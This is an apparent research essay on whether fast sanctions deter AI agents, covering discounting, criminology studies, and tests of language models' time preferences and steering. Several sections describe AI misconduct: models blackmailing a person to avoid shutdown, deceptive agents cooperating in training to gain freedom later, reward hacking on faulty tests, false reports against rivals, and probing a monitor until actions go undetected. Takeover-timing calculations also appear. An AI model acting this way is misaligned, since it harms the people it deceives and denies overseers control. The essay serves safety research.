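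They call this behaviour risk-seeking, by which they mean ignoring how bad the bad outcomes are. They prove that it appears when the budget is small and the end of the horizon is near. With a long horizon and a small budget, the same agent becomes cautious, because it would lose all its later rewards if the budget ran out. In one simulation, the agent stopped choosing the risky action when its horizon grew from 100 to 200 steps.

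This is a serious problem for an agent whose horizon ends just past the sanction, especially if it owns little. Such an agent could do a great deal of harm without a hidden takeover plan. For example, an agent running a chemical plant could accept a small chance of a disaster because it has only a few steps' reward to lose.

One possible reply relies on another of the paper's results, that an agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the best true average, whatever its horizon. In the assistant's last exchange, this happens once the budget exceeds 50. An enforcer could therefore keep a substantial balance at risk until the end of the job. That would be safer with an unambitious agent than with one that might spend the balance on gaining power. It works only for losses the balance can cover, so an agent that can cause a disaster also needs physical limits on its actions.

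### The danger of threats themselves

Carlsmith objects to deterrence even where it might work. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith recommends rewarding AI systems for cooperating and being very wary of punishing them for not cooperating.

Part of the worry about threats is moral, because AI systems may have interests that matter. If they do, developers would be creating them, shaping their motives, and threatening them without giving them a fair way to refuse the work. Carlsmith thinks any punishment should at least be humane, proportionate and sensitive to what the offender understood, and doubts that existing human practice sets a high enough standard.

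The other part is practical. Carrying out a threat makes things worse for another agent, often when doing so no longer serves any other purpose. Carlsmith considers this perhaps the worst way the future could go wrong if it happens between very powerful agents. If humans introduce threats first, they make this outcome more likely and may later be threatened themselves.

Carlsmith counts an action as a threat if people take it only, or mainly, because the AI doesn't want it. Retraining a model after bad behaviour isn't necessarily a threat in this sense. The same reasoning applies to ending a task to stop an intrusion or withdrawing a tool that an agent has misused, since people would have reason to do both even if no agent minded. A fine set at twice the gain purely to discourage misconduct is a threat. Supporters of fast sanctions could therefore answer much of the objection by preferring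 measures that also contain the harm.

Supporters of sanctions could add that short-sighted agents have little reason to build up the means to retaliate, so threats against them are less likely to escalate. But this addresses only the practical worry about escalation. If an AI's interests matter morally, making it indifferent to its own future doesn't obviously make punishing it acceptable.

### Where the two sides part

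Rewards, like threats, depend on the balance of power. Carlsmith notes that a sufficiently dominant AI could get more by taking control than from any reward people offered, and is therefore most hopeful about rewarding weaker, earlier systems. The disagreement over patience likewise depends on whether humans can still impose sanctions and whether the agent could take over.

If humans can't impose sanctions, a short horizon removes the agent's reason to keep people productive and has no offsetting benefit. Thompson's preference for patience then makes sense, though the result is grim. If humans can impose sanctions and the agent has no prospect of taking over, patience is harmless and makes the agent easier to deter with threats. The two sides conflict when sanctions still work but a patient agent could escape them for good.

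Salib and Goldstein's numbers can illustrate that case if an attack takes time. Suppose the AI must spend 10 at the outset and then prepare for 200 rounds, trading normally throughout. With a probability $q$ of success, and nothing if it fails, it attacks when

$$\gamma^{200}\left(5000q - \frac{3}{1-\gamma}\right) > 10$$

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Effective horizons at which the AI attacks |
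|---|---|
| 100% | about 33 to 1,660 rounds |
| 10% | about 58 to 154 rounds |
| 5% | none |

When success is certain, only agents with an effective horizon between 33 and 1,660 rounds would attack. The prize is too distant for agents with shorter horizons, and those with longer horizons would rather keep trading. A sanction worth twice the gain and ten rounds away deters agents with horizons of about 15 rounds or more, but those with horizons between 15 and 33 rounds would not attack anyway.

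If preparation takes only 20 rounds, agents with horizons as short as four rounds will attack, and that range disappears. Very patient agents still prefer to trade. A developer who expects takeovers to become quick therefore has some reason to try to make its agent very patient, but would have to be confident of succeeding, because a moderately patient agent would attack.

Making takeovers harder helps at both short and long planning horizons. If a takeover has a 10% chance of success, agents are dangerous at far fewer horizons. At 5%, an attack isn't worthwhile for an agent with any level of patience.

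## Whether faster punishment deters people more

Much of the confidence in fast sanctions comes from criminology, where belief in swiftness is much stronger than the evidence for it. Dušek and Traxler surveyed scholars who had published on crime in economics, law and criminology journals. Of the 255 who answered the question, 48% thought swiftness plays a major role in deterrence, and 24% thought it plays at least a minor one. When asked about the evidence, 35% of respondents knew of none and another 22% called it scarce.

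Evidence is scarce partly because slow cases differ from quick ones in other ways that can also affect whether the person offends again. For example, they may be more complicated or involve a suspect who refuses to cooperate. Researchers therefore look for delays unrelated to the offender.

### Speeding tickets sent early and late

Dušek and Traxler found such delays in Říčany, a town near Prague. Cameras on five commuter roads measured each car's average speed over several hundred metres and recorded its number plate, so the researchers could track each car before and after a ticket. They focused on cars caught 14 to 23 km/h over the limit, where the fine was about $40.

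When the system started in 2014, the police approved the cameras one at a time and the town then fell behind with its paperwork, so some of the 14,250 tickets in this part of the study went out within days and others after three months. From October 2015 to January 2017, software put each day's offences in random order. This randomized which of another 11,250 tickets went out within four days and which were held longer, typically for two to four weeks.

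The share of rides above the speed limit fell by 34 to 44% after any kind of ticket and stayed down throughout the 24 weeks of tracking. The ticket's delay made no detectable difference. The table compares early and late tickets with ordinary ones, alongside the average forecast from the survey.

| Outcome | Ticket sent | Experts' forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in speeding | within 4 days | 5.6 points larger | 0.4 points larger, within the margin of error |
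| Fall in speeding | after 4 to 8 weeks | 3.4 points smaller | 0.1 points larger, within the margin of error |
| Fines paid on time | within 4 days | 0.6 points more | 1 point more, within the margin of error |
| Fines paid on time | after 4 to 8 weeks | 12.4 points fewer | 5.3 points fewer |

Late tickets made drivers slower to pay. Normally about 72% paid within the 15 days allowed, and delays of four weeks or more reduced that rate by 7 to 9%. A three-month delay lowered it about as much as a five-week delay, so drivers were probably not waiting for the one-year limit for collecting fines to run out. Sending tickets the day after the offence seemed to raise prompt payment by about 4 percentage points, though that estimate is imprecise.

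Dušek and Traxler explain both results by what drivers learn from a ticket. Drivers learn that the cameras work and that speeding costs money, and they learn this equally well from a late ticket. But they can't tell from a ticket what happens to people who don't pay, so they have to guess. A ticket that arrives two months after the offence suggests that the office is disorganised and may never pursue unpaid fines.

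The speeding result counts against Beccaria's idea that people learn more from a penalty that closely follows the offence. It is weaker evidence about whether the threat of a fast penalty deters people. The study measured how drivers behaved after a ticket, and those who had never received one had little way of knowing how quickly the town sent them. It therefore can't show whether advertising next-day fines would have led fewer people to speed.

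Fast tickets were still worthwhile because drivers slowed down only once the ticket arrived, so a three-month delay meant three more months of driving at the old speed. Dušek and Traxler's findings were unchanged when Dušek presented them in Hamburg in June 2026.

### How impatient offenders are

How much a delay weakens a threat depends on how heavily offenders discount the future. In *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016) estimated that discounting from a 2006 mass pardon in Italy, which released more than 20,000 prisoners with less than three years left to serve. Anyone who reoffended would have the unserved time added to their new sentence.

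About 22% of the people released were back in prison within 17 months. Two people with the same original sentence could face different penalties for the same new crime, depending only on when they had entered prison. An extra year of threatened prison deters less at the end of a long sentence than at the end of a short one, and the size of that difference can be used to estimate how heavily people discount future punishment. The average discount factor was 0.74 a year, but estimates varied widely between groups. The table shows what some of them imply for a delayed punishment.

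| Group | Discount factor per year | Weight lost after 100 days | Weight lost after a year | Time until half the weight is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 0.66 | 11% | 34% | 1.7 years |
| Average | 0.74 | 8% | 26% | 2.3 years |
| People convicted of organising prostitution | 0.92 | 2% | 8% | 8.3 years |
| Most educated | 0.99 | 0.3% | 1% | 69 years |

Mastrobuoni and Rivers conclude that lengthening sentences adds less deterrence when offenders discount the future more heavily. At an annual discount factor of 0.74, doubling a five-year sentence makes it seem only 22% worse to the offender, and doubling a ten-year sentence makes it seem 5% worse. At 0.95, a more conventional figure for the general population, the increases would be 77% and 60%.

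The estimates also help to interpret the speeding study. Suppose Czech drivers were as impatient as the average released prisoner and expected every future ticket to take 100 days. They would then treat the fine as if it were 8% smaller. If their response shrank in proportion, the fall in speeding would drop by about 0.9 points from 10.8. The study's margin of error was more than a point either way, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size, but it does rule out one as large as the experts predicted.

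A survey by Nagin and Greg Pogarsky had a similar result. They asked 252 students at the University of Arizona about drinking and driving, and varied the penalties. The likelihood and severity of punishment predicted whether students said they would offend, but its swiftness did not. Severity mattered less to students who focused on the present, as expected if they discount the future more. People can evidently discount future punishment without responding noticeably to the delays researchers usually study.

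### When waiting is part of the punishment

If people discount the future, they should want to postpone a punishment. Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, gave young adults scenarios that varied the type, severity and timing of a sanction, and found that participants strongly preferred immediate sanctions, though less so for fines. Jaynes and Wilson suggest that waiting brings unpleasant emotions, which people would accept some loss to avoid.

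If waiting for punishment is itself unpleasant, a delay adds to the punishment. *Court Delays and Criminal Recidivism* (Andersen, 2023) cites interviews in which Norwegians waiting to go to prison called the wait a sentence before the sentence. They could not get on with their lives, and the time did not count towards their release.

None of these studies puts dread and discounting into one formula, but it is easy to do. Let a punishment of size $L$ arrive after $d$ months, and let each month of waiting be as bad as a loss of $w$. The whole prospect then weighs

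$$\gamma^{d}L + w\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{d-1})$$

A longer delay increases the total discounted harm from waiting and punishment whenever $w > (1-\gamma)L$, where $w$ is the harm from one period of waiting, $L$ is the harm from the punishment, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor per period. A discount factor of 0.74 a year is about 0.975 a month, so delay increases the total if a month of waiting is more than about 2.5% as bad as the punishment. Even mild dread could therefore cancel or reverse the effect of discounting, which may be one reason studies of people find so little effect of delay.

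In *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2021) used a laboratory experiment at Harvard to test the effect of waiting. The 296 participants played 28 rounds of a game in which they guessed which of 32 cards the computer had drawn. A right guess paid $1 and a wrong one $0.40. Four times, they could cheat by looking at the card first, but doing so also reduced a donation to charity. Cheaters had a 25% chance of being caught, in which case they lost $1 and sat out a round.

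The team varied when cheaters learned whether they had been caught and when they received the punishment:

| Cheaters learned the result | Punishment came | Chances to cheat that people took |
|---|---|---|
| At once | in the next round | 38.2% |
| At once | three rounds after cheating | 53.2% |
| After two rounds | three rounds after cheating | 50.4% |
| After two rounds | five rounds after cheating | 37.5% |

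The fastest and slowest punishments deterred best, and about equally well. Both differed from the second row by about 15 points, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. The differences from the third row were less certain. People who had already cheated once showed the same pattern. But when Buckenmaier and colleagues analysed men and women separately, the effects were statistically significant only among women.

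Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2018), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, compared the results with three theories. Discounting predicts more cheating the longer punishment is delayed, while dread predicts less. Under the third theory, people gradually get used to a coming loss, so it can hurt least after a moderate delay. Only the third theory fits the results, but the team had not designed the experiment to test it. The experiment had no version in which cheaters learned the result at once and then waited five rounds, so it can't separate the effect of the wait's length from the effect of uncertainty.

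The experiment provides even less evidence about discounting, which it was designed to minimise. The delays lasted only minutes, and everyone received their money at the end of the session, regardless of when they were fined. Even after allowing for the punishment, cheating was worth about $0.65 a round, compared with $0.42 for an honest guess. An agent that only maximised expected money would therefore have cheated at every opportunity in all four versions, so something else, such as conscience or dislike of risk, must have restrained people.

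### Court delays and crime

Real courts take months, so discounting can have a larger effect. In *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues compared 41 police areas in England and Wales between 1994 and 2008. They measured the average time from an offence to the end of court proceedings, which was 104 days for theft. They then compared these delays with crime the following year, controlling for detection rates, sentence lengths and local conditions.

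A 10% longer wait for punishment was associated with 0.5 to 0.7% more theft. Delay had no statistically significant effect on burglary or violence. Detection had a stronger association with theft, which was 2 to 3% lower when the detection rate was 10% higher. Abramovaite and colleagues suggest that thieves weigh gains and losses, whereas emotion more often drives violence.

The estimates for theft and burglary were both about 0.5%, but the burglary estimate was less precise because it was based on far fewer observations. Only the estimate for violence was close to zero.

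Discounting probably doesn't explain the result on theft either. For an offender with a discount factor of 0.74, ten extra days of waiting reduce a punishment's weight by less than 1%. In the same study, 10% longer sentences had no clear effect on theft, so a change a tenth of that size would probably have little effect. Slow courts may instead leave thieves free to steal for longer, or rising crime may cause the delays. Abramovaite and colleagues tried to limit the second problem by using the previous year's waiting times, and they argue that absent witnesses and poor administration cause many delays.

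Other work on delay is just as mixed. Abramovaite and colleagues cite a study of drink-drivers in New York that found no effect, and one from Dallas that found people arrested sooner reoffended less, though the benefit faded after 30 days. An older study found that quicker executions did not reduce homicide. Dušek and Traxler mention a link between court delays and crime across Italian regions, and a Czech reform that shortened criminal procedure but had only weak effects on burglary and embezzlement.

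Andersen's study offers some of the best evidence on long delays. In 2007 Denmark merged its police districts and courts, which created backlogs for every type of case. Someone charged during the reform waited longer than a similar person charged before it, for reasons unrelated to either person. Andersen used this difference to estimate how waiting affected new crimes over five years.

Longer waits reduced new offences at first, while most people's cases were still open, but offending rose after judgment. By the end of the five years, longer waits had made no difference to the share of people convicted again, but those who did reoffend had committed more crimes. Andersen suggests that the authorities watch people more closely while a case is pending. An open case may also deter people by itself, since a new offence could make the outcome worse. If so, a pending judgment restrains people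 much as a gradually repaid deposit would restrain an agent.

Andersen calls the results highly suggestive, because other things in Denmark may have changed at the same time. By contrast, an earlier study of his found that very young men who went to prison sooner reoffended more. But they were also younger when they were punished, and younger people commit more crime anyway.

Delay can also change how severe the punishment is. *Temporal Frictions and Judicial Outcomes* (2025) finds that court delays correlate with the severity of punishment, so a simple comparison of slow and fast cases would mix the effects of delay and severity. Experiments described in Scientific American's *Why Delays in Delivering Justice Lead to Harsher Sentencing* suggest one reason for the correlation. Participants chose harsher punishments after a delay because they felt that the offender had unfairly benefited from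 the extra time, even when a court backlog had caused a six-month wait. For an offender with an annual discount factor of 0.74, a sentence would have to be about 16% harsher to make up for six months' delay. If judges react like the participants, their harsher sentences could therefore hide some of the effect of discounting, at least among offenders who expect them.

### Hawaii's probation programme

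The best-known argument for swift punishment comes from a probation programme in Hawaii. In 2004 Judge Steven Alm began a pilot called HOPE (Hawaii Opportunity Probation with Enforcement) for drug offenders and others likely to reoffend. Each time officers detected a violation, such as a failed drug test or a missed appointment, the person went to jail almost immediately, typically for several days. The first evaluation reported less drug use, less crime and less time in prison, and estimated savings of about $6,000 per participant each year.

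The programme spread elsewhere, but later trials failed to reproduce the results. Andersen cites a multi-site evaluation which concluded that HOPE was unlikely to have had any meaningful effect on reoffending.

Dušek and Traxler point out that even the original success could not have shown that swiftness works, because the programme changed the certainty and severity of punishment at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that before the programme one violation in five was punished, a year later, and that afterwards every violation was punished within days. For a person with a yearly discount factor of 0.74, the extra speed would make the threat about 1.35 times as strong, while the extra certainty would make it five times as strong. An evaluation would measure only the combined effect, and most of it would come from certainty.

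Likewise, the failed trials are evidence against the package as a whole, but they cannot show that speeding up punishment while keeping everything else the same would have no effect.

A trial that Nagin considers convincing has a similar problem. Weisburd and colleagues randomly assigned different methods of getting people to pay overdue court fines, and found that the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was very effective, a result they called the "miracle of the cells". Jail was both close and nearly certain for those who didn't pay, so either its speed or its certainty could explain the result. Nagin concludes from the wider evidence that the certainty of being caught is the strongest deterrent, more than the severity of the punishment.

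### What carries over to AI agents

The oldest evidence that faster punishment deters more comes from psychological experiments, some of them on children, in which punishment followed the act within seconds or a little later. Dušek and Traxler note that criminologists have questioned whether findings about such short delays apply to the justice system. These delays matter most when the learner has to work out what the punishment was for, which an AI agent would not have to do if the notice named the action.

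Dread may not carry over to AI agents either. If an agent has no dread to offset the effect of discounting, the speed of punishment should matter more for it than for people. A language model trained on human writing might produce text saying it would rather get a penalty over with, but experiments are needed to test whether this stated preference affects its choices.

People also start to face consequences before a court rules. Nagin points out that someone who is arrested can lose the respect of family and friends, and sometimes their livelihood, whatever the sentence turns out to be. The official delay is therefore longer than the time offenders wait for their first loss. An AI agent loses nothing until the sanction takes effect, unless its overseers restrict it as soon as they suspect wrongdoing.

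Discounting should affect AI agents too, but we can't infer much from the human studies about how strong its effect would be. Even the impatient offenders in Italy look much further ahead than a short-sighted agent. On average, a punishment loses half its weight for them after 2.3 years, which is about 1.2 million steps for an agent that makes one decision a minute. It loses half its weight after 69 steps for an agent with γ = 0.99, and after seven for one with γ = 0.9. So the weak results for people are no reason to expect slow sanctions to deter short-sighted agents, but they don't directly support fast sanctions either.

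Delay may weaken deterrence even for perfectly patient agents if it makes them think enforcement is less likely. Late tickets seem to have made Czech drivers doubt that anyone would collect the fine. If a late sanction lowered an agent's estimate of the chance of enforcement from 50% to 40%, the fine would have to be a quarter larger to deter the same misdeed, whatever the agent's discount factor. This reason for speed applies only to agents that keep a record of earlier sanctions, as the firms in the simulated market did, or receive one from their overseers.

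The practical benefit of fast tickets could also be much larger for software. If an agent makes one decision a minute and changes its behaviour only after a sanction, a thirty-day delay gives it 43,200 chances to repeat the misdeed. An enforcer could shorten that period by sending a warning as soon as it detects the misdeed and deciding on the penalty later.

But an immediate response also reveals exactly which action the monitor detected, so an agent can try variations until one goes undetected. A delayed response to a whole batch of actions reveals less, but it also makes it harder for an honest agent to tell what it did wrong, unless the notice explains it.

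## What tests on language models show about horizons and sanctions

Psychologists measure people's patience by offering them a choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Researchers have given language models the same choice, and most of the answers suggest that the models are more patient than people.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 such choices, and summarised the answers as a daily hyperbolic discount rate, $k$. People had a $k$ of about 0.013, so a payment lost half its value to them after 77 days. The models' rates were three to eight times lower. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports median rates between 0.0003 and 0.006 for seven models.

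In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of the repeats, and calculated the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. The rate ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

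The table applies these results to the earlier example, in which a takeover brings an expected prize of 1,000 times its cost. The last column shows how long the takeover would have to take for an agent with that discounting to decline it. The calculation extends the curves far beyond the delays tested.

| Measurement | Time until half the weight is gone | Weight after 30 days | Takeover delay at which the agent declines |
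|---|---|---|---|
| People, $k$ = 0.013 | 77 days | 0.72 | 210 years |
| Least patient of the seven models, $k$ = 0.006 | 167 days | 0.85 | 456 years |
| Most patient of the seven models, $k$ = 0.0003 | 9 years | 0.99 | 9,100 years |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11.4% interest | 6 years | 0.99 | 61 years |
| GPT-5 mini, 3.8% interest | 18 years | 0.997 | 182 years |

If these figures described what the models wanted for themselves, a sanction thirty days away would keep most of its deterrent effect. But the models would be much too patient for any realistic window, since nobody expects a takeover to need sixty years of preparation.

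The first row is a reason to distrust the last column. Few people would work towards a reward two centuries away, so a curve fitted to small sums and short delays probably exaggerates concern for the distant future. The results also depend heavily on the type of curve. The model with a $k$ of 0.006 discounts the next few months more heavily than Claude 3.5 Sonnet does, yet in the table it would pursue a takeover seven times as slow, only because the calculation assumes hyperbolic discounting for that model and a constant interest rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call it an open question whether the hyperbolic curve fits language models at all.

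### Whether the answers stay the same

A measured discount rate is useful to an enforcer only if it holds in other situations. Fish and colleagues repeated the test on six models, giving the user one of 36 names in the prompt. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in interest rates, and the name had no significant effect. Newer models tended to answer more consistently.

Other changes in wording matter more. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wording that put the models under pressure raised $k$ by a factor of 2.8 on average. Most of the effect came from four of the seven models, while $k$ did not change for GPT-5.6, Kimi and Claude Sonnet. A scenario that described strain without mentioning pressure had a much smaller effect, which disappeared when the researchers excluded sets of answers that gave the same letter to every question.

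If pressure raised an agent's $k$ from 0.006 to 0.017, a fine due in 100 days would have to be about two-thirds larger to deter the same misdeed. An enforcer who had measured $k$ without that pressure would set the fine too low.

Smaller models can fail in more basic ways. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and gave it a deadline by which the investment had to pay off. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the six-month option could meet it, but the model chose the ten-year option 47 to 53% of the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options, and raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

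This comes close to directly testing a hard horizon set by instruction. A model that ignores the deadline half the time would also pursue some payoffs beyond it. Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respected the deadline in 95 to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did too, but they relied on a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found a different irregularity in Qwen3-4B, even when the model reasoned before answering. The longer the delay, the less extra money it took for the model to choose to wait. No discount factor below 1 produces that pattern. The larger Qwen3-8B behaved more normally. It took more extra money for the model to choose longer delays, although it hardly discounted rewards over short ones.

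A small model may therefore have no horizon that an enforcer could match a sanction to. Recent large models do seem to have fairly consistent preferences in simple choices about money, at least when nobody pressures them.

### Changing a model's patience

The easiest way to change a model's choices is to tell it how patient to be. Fish and colleagues told models that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular annual interest rate between 1% and 20%. The 15 models they tested this way followed the instruction with an average accuracy of at least 94%.

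In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) changed the model's internal processing instead. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text, as it processed short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions. One question was about planning a project. The short-term answer was what the team could deliver in thirty days, and the long-term answer was what position it wanted in ten years.

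The researchers subtracted the model's average activations for short-term answers from those for long-term answers to get a direction. They then added a multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it wrote new answers. A positive multiple pushed the model towards long-term answers, and a negative one towards short-term answers.

To test the effect, researchers posed as a user who could take some money now or more money later, and asked the model which to choose. The delays ran from an hour to ten years, and the later sum was between 1 and 100 times the immediate one. They used the replies to calculate an indifference ratio, which is the smallest ratio of later to immediate payment at which the model recommended waiting.

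| Steering | Average indifference ratio | Answers that chose the later payment |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term, at full strength | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Long-term, at full strength | 1.12 | 80.4% |

At a delay of ten years, the ratio under short-term steering was more than 56 times the ratio under long-term steering. The real gap could be larger, because the model under short-term steering chose the immediate money in every valid answer, even when the later sum was 100 times as much. The test therefore couldn't measure how much more the model would have required. Adding a random direction of the same size had smaller effects and did not consistently make the model more or less patient.

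Most of the change occurred at long delays, which is roughly what a designer of limited horizons would want, because nearby sanctions keep more of their weight than distant prizes do. But steering produced a gradual change instead of a cut-off, and the test can't establish that steering would rule out a takeover. Refusing 100 times the money in ten years implies an annual discount factor of at most 0.63. At exactly 0.63, an agent would still find the takeover in the example worthwhile if the takeover took less than 15 years.

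Short-term steering also made the model worse at planning. When Mráz and Shenk gave it 180 requests for multi-day travel itineraries, the itineraries passed a smaller share of common-sense checks under short-term steering and a larger share under moderate long-term steering. Very strong long-term steering also reduced the share, so part of the damage from short-term steering may come from disturbing the model's activations rather than from shortening its horizon. At full strength, the steering addition was more than a third the size of the activations.

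The direction may also reflect more than time preference, because the long-term answers used to build it were often more abstract and preventive, and the short-term ones more urgent. Mráz and Shenk tested only one model, with its written reasoning switched off, and did not check whether asking the model to think short-term would have worked as well.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a similar method on their smaller model. At one layer, it made the long-term completion about 3.4 times as likely relative to the short-term one. Steering worked best at layers before the one where the researchers could read the model's preference most accurately. The model's activations also ordered time horizons from seconds to centuries, but when it had a deadline to meet, its choices followed the order in which the options were presented. An overseer could therefore find a clear representation of time inside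 a model that made little use of it.

### What choices about money leave out

None of these tests offers the model anything it could use. Fish and colleagues asked models to choose on a user's behalf, and Mráz and Shenk asked for advice. A sensible answer depends on interest rates and the user's needs. A financial adviser may tell every client to save for retirement and still spend each month's salary within a week. Similarly, a model's answers in these tests may not show how it would weigh delayed rewards of its own.

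A language model's own time preferences could differ even more from its advice. A model with a discount factor of 0 that optimized only for approval of its current answer would still recommend waiting for the larger payment whenever it predicted that people would approve. MONA trains agents in a similar way. Models also readily adopt an interest rate given in the prompt, which suggests that they treat the user's patience as part of the task.

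Mráz and Shenk also worry that a model could pursue its goals over a different horizon from the one it presents to users. That would be hard to detect from its answers alone. The same doubt applies to steering, because a model that has learned to give short-term advice may still be interested in its own long-term prospects, if it has any.

A more informative test would offer an agent something its task requires, so that its choice affects whether it succeeds. Halfway through a long programming job, for instance, researchers could offer it ten minutes of extra computing time immediately or thirty minutes after another hundred steps. They could then repeat the offer with resources that arrive only after the job ends, and see whether the agent gives up anything to get them. An agent that did so would have goals that extend beyond its task, which the limited-horizon design tries to prevent.

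### Why short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted agent

Developers could also try to train an agent to ignore the future by rewarding it only for immediate results. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Hubinger and a co-author, distinguishes this training from myopic cognition, which concerns how the trained agent makes decisions. The training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it.

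David Krueger and colleagues showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that agents trained only on immediate reward can still learn to pursue later benefits. They built simple environments in which an agent could do better later by accepting less now. Some agents learned to do this after the researchers added meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts or selects learners by how well they perform over a longer period. Some agents trained by Q-learning did it too. In these tests, the researchers solved the problem by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that no agent benefited from its own earlier actions.

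Something similar could happen with language models if a developer rewarded a model only for its next action but then kept whichever version did best on day-long tasks. That selection would be an outer process with a long horizon. The MONA experiments are more encouraging, but they don't show how the trained models would weigh a later loss in an unrelated task.

*Open Problems in Myopia* also describes how an agent could care only about the present and still act as if it cared about the future. In its example game, pressing a button adds 1 to the agent's reward in the current episode and subtracts 10 from its reward in the next. In effect, the press is a misdeed and the loss is a sanction that arrives one episode later. An agent that cares only about the current episode should always press.

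It might refrain for several reasons:

- The agent may reason that its earlier and later versions think alike. If it presses, the previous version presumably pressed as well, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9 in this episode. If it refrains, the previous version presumably refrained, and it gets 0.
- It may not know where it is in time. Suppose pressing costs 10 to every version after step 1,000. An agent that sees more than a 10% chance of already being past that step expects to lose more than the 1 it would gain.
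- Its immediate goal may have nothing to do with the reward. An agent that simply wants not to press the button right now is completely short-sighted and never presses it.

Hubinger wants agents that always press, because a deceptive agent would also sacrifice reward now for reward later. It might cooperate throughout training only to gain the freedom to do something else afterwards.

So a later sanction might deter an agent whose discount factor is 0. But the reasoning that lets the sanction work could also lead the agent to pursue long plans, because it makes the agent act on behalf of its future versions. A developer who saw such an agent respond to a distant threat should not conclude that its horizon ends just past the sanction.

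As a remedy, Hubinger proposes deliberately limiting how an agent makes decisions, so that it never cooperates with copies of itself and never doubts which moment it is in. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, comes close. However, an agent using it might do better by rewriting itself to reason differently, which would give it a motive to do so.

### Telling a model that someone may check

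*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of a threat. It builds on earlier experiments in which language models, playing a company's AI agent, blackmailed the person about to switch them off. The 2026 paper tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1, adding a sentence to their instructions that gave the probability of an audit as 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95%.

Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model, as the stated probability rose. The models also discussed the probability more in their written reasoning. This is some evidence that threats can influence an AI that already expects to be shut down, although these models were acting in a fictional scenario.

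The fall could have causes other than the threat of a sanction. An audit might expose the blackmail before it worked, which would lower the expected gain even without punishment. Mentioning audits might also suggest to a model that researchers are testing it. In a separate condition, the models were told that the scenario was an evaluation. Sonnet 4 behaved about as well there as it did under a high probability of monitoring, so suspicion of a test could explain its improvement. Opus 4 hardly changed, which makes that explanation much less likely for it.

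In other versions, the instructions named a consequence, such as layoffs in the engineering team or the deactivation of other AI agents. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but naming them had no consistent effect. This doesn't show that severity is irrelevant, because the named losses fell on other people and other agents. The models also already faced deactivation themselves, which left little room for a harsher threat.

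Evidence on fines is more limited. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compares how often agents followed a rule with no fine and with a small fine when employees pressed them to break the rule. In most of the reported comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, the agents always complied without a fine, so a fine could not raise compliance. When employees claimed the matter was urgent, GPT-OSS-120B complied 63% of the time with no fine and 45% with a small fine. The difference may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that a small fine helps.

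### Immediate removal

The simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* used a much harsher and faster penalty. Language-model agents competed to market products, win users for a chatbot or catch fish from a shared lake, and they could report one another for breaking the rules. In the simplest version, any report immediately removed the target, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

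Half the agents in each simulation were bad actors. Some had learned bad habits from training on insecure code and bad advice, and others were told to win at all costs. They broke the rules despite the threat of removal. The researchers measured how quickly enforcement removed rule-breakers and compliant agents, but not whether it made agents break the rules less often. Their results are about incapacitation and provide little evidence about deterrence.

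The marketing and chatbot simulations illustrate how a fast sanction can lose its deterrent effect. Badly trained agents filed false reports against competitors, and compliant agents lost their places nearly as fast as rule-breakers did. Because complying barely reduced the risk of removal, even an agent that cared greatly about removal would have had little reason to comply.

Punishing false reports worked only in some settings. Under one rule, a program checked each report and removed the reporter if it classified the report as invalid. This rule gave the best results of any against agents explicitly told to abuse the system. In the chatbot simulation with badly trained agents, however, it did worse than removing agents at random, partly because it also removed compliant agents who had made honest mistakes.

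The most reliable rule left false reporters in the game but gave their later reports less influence. It scored each agent's reliability as

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+k\,(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

where $v$ is the number of valid reports the agent has made, $f$ is the number of false ones, and $k$ is a penalty factor, unrelated to the discount rate. Every agent starts at 2/3. With $k = 3$, one false report lowers the score to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. The rule came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad actor.

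### When agents see others fail

People can learn from seeing others punished, which is why Beccaria wanted punishments to be public. When AI agents share their work, those that see an offence can also learn how to commit it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

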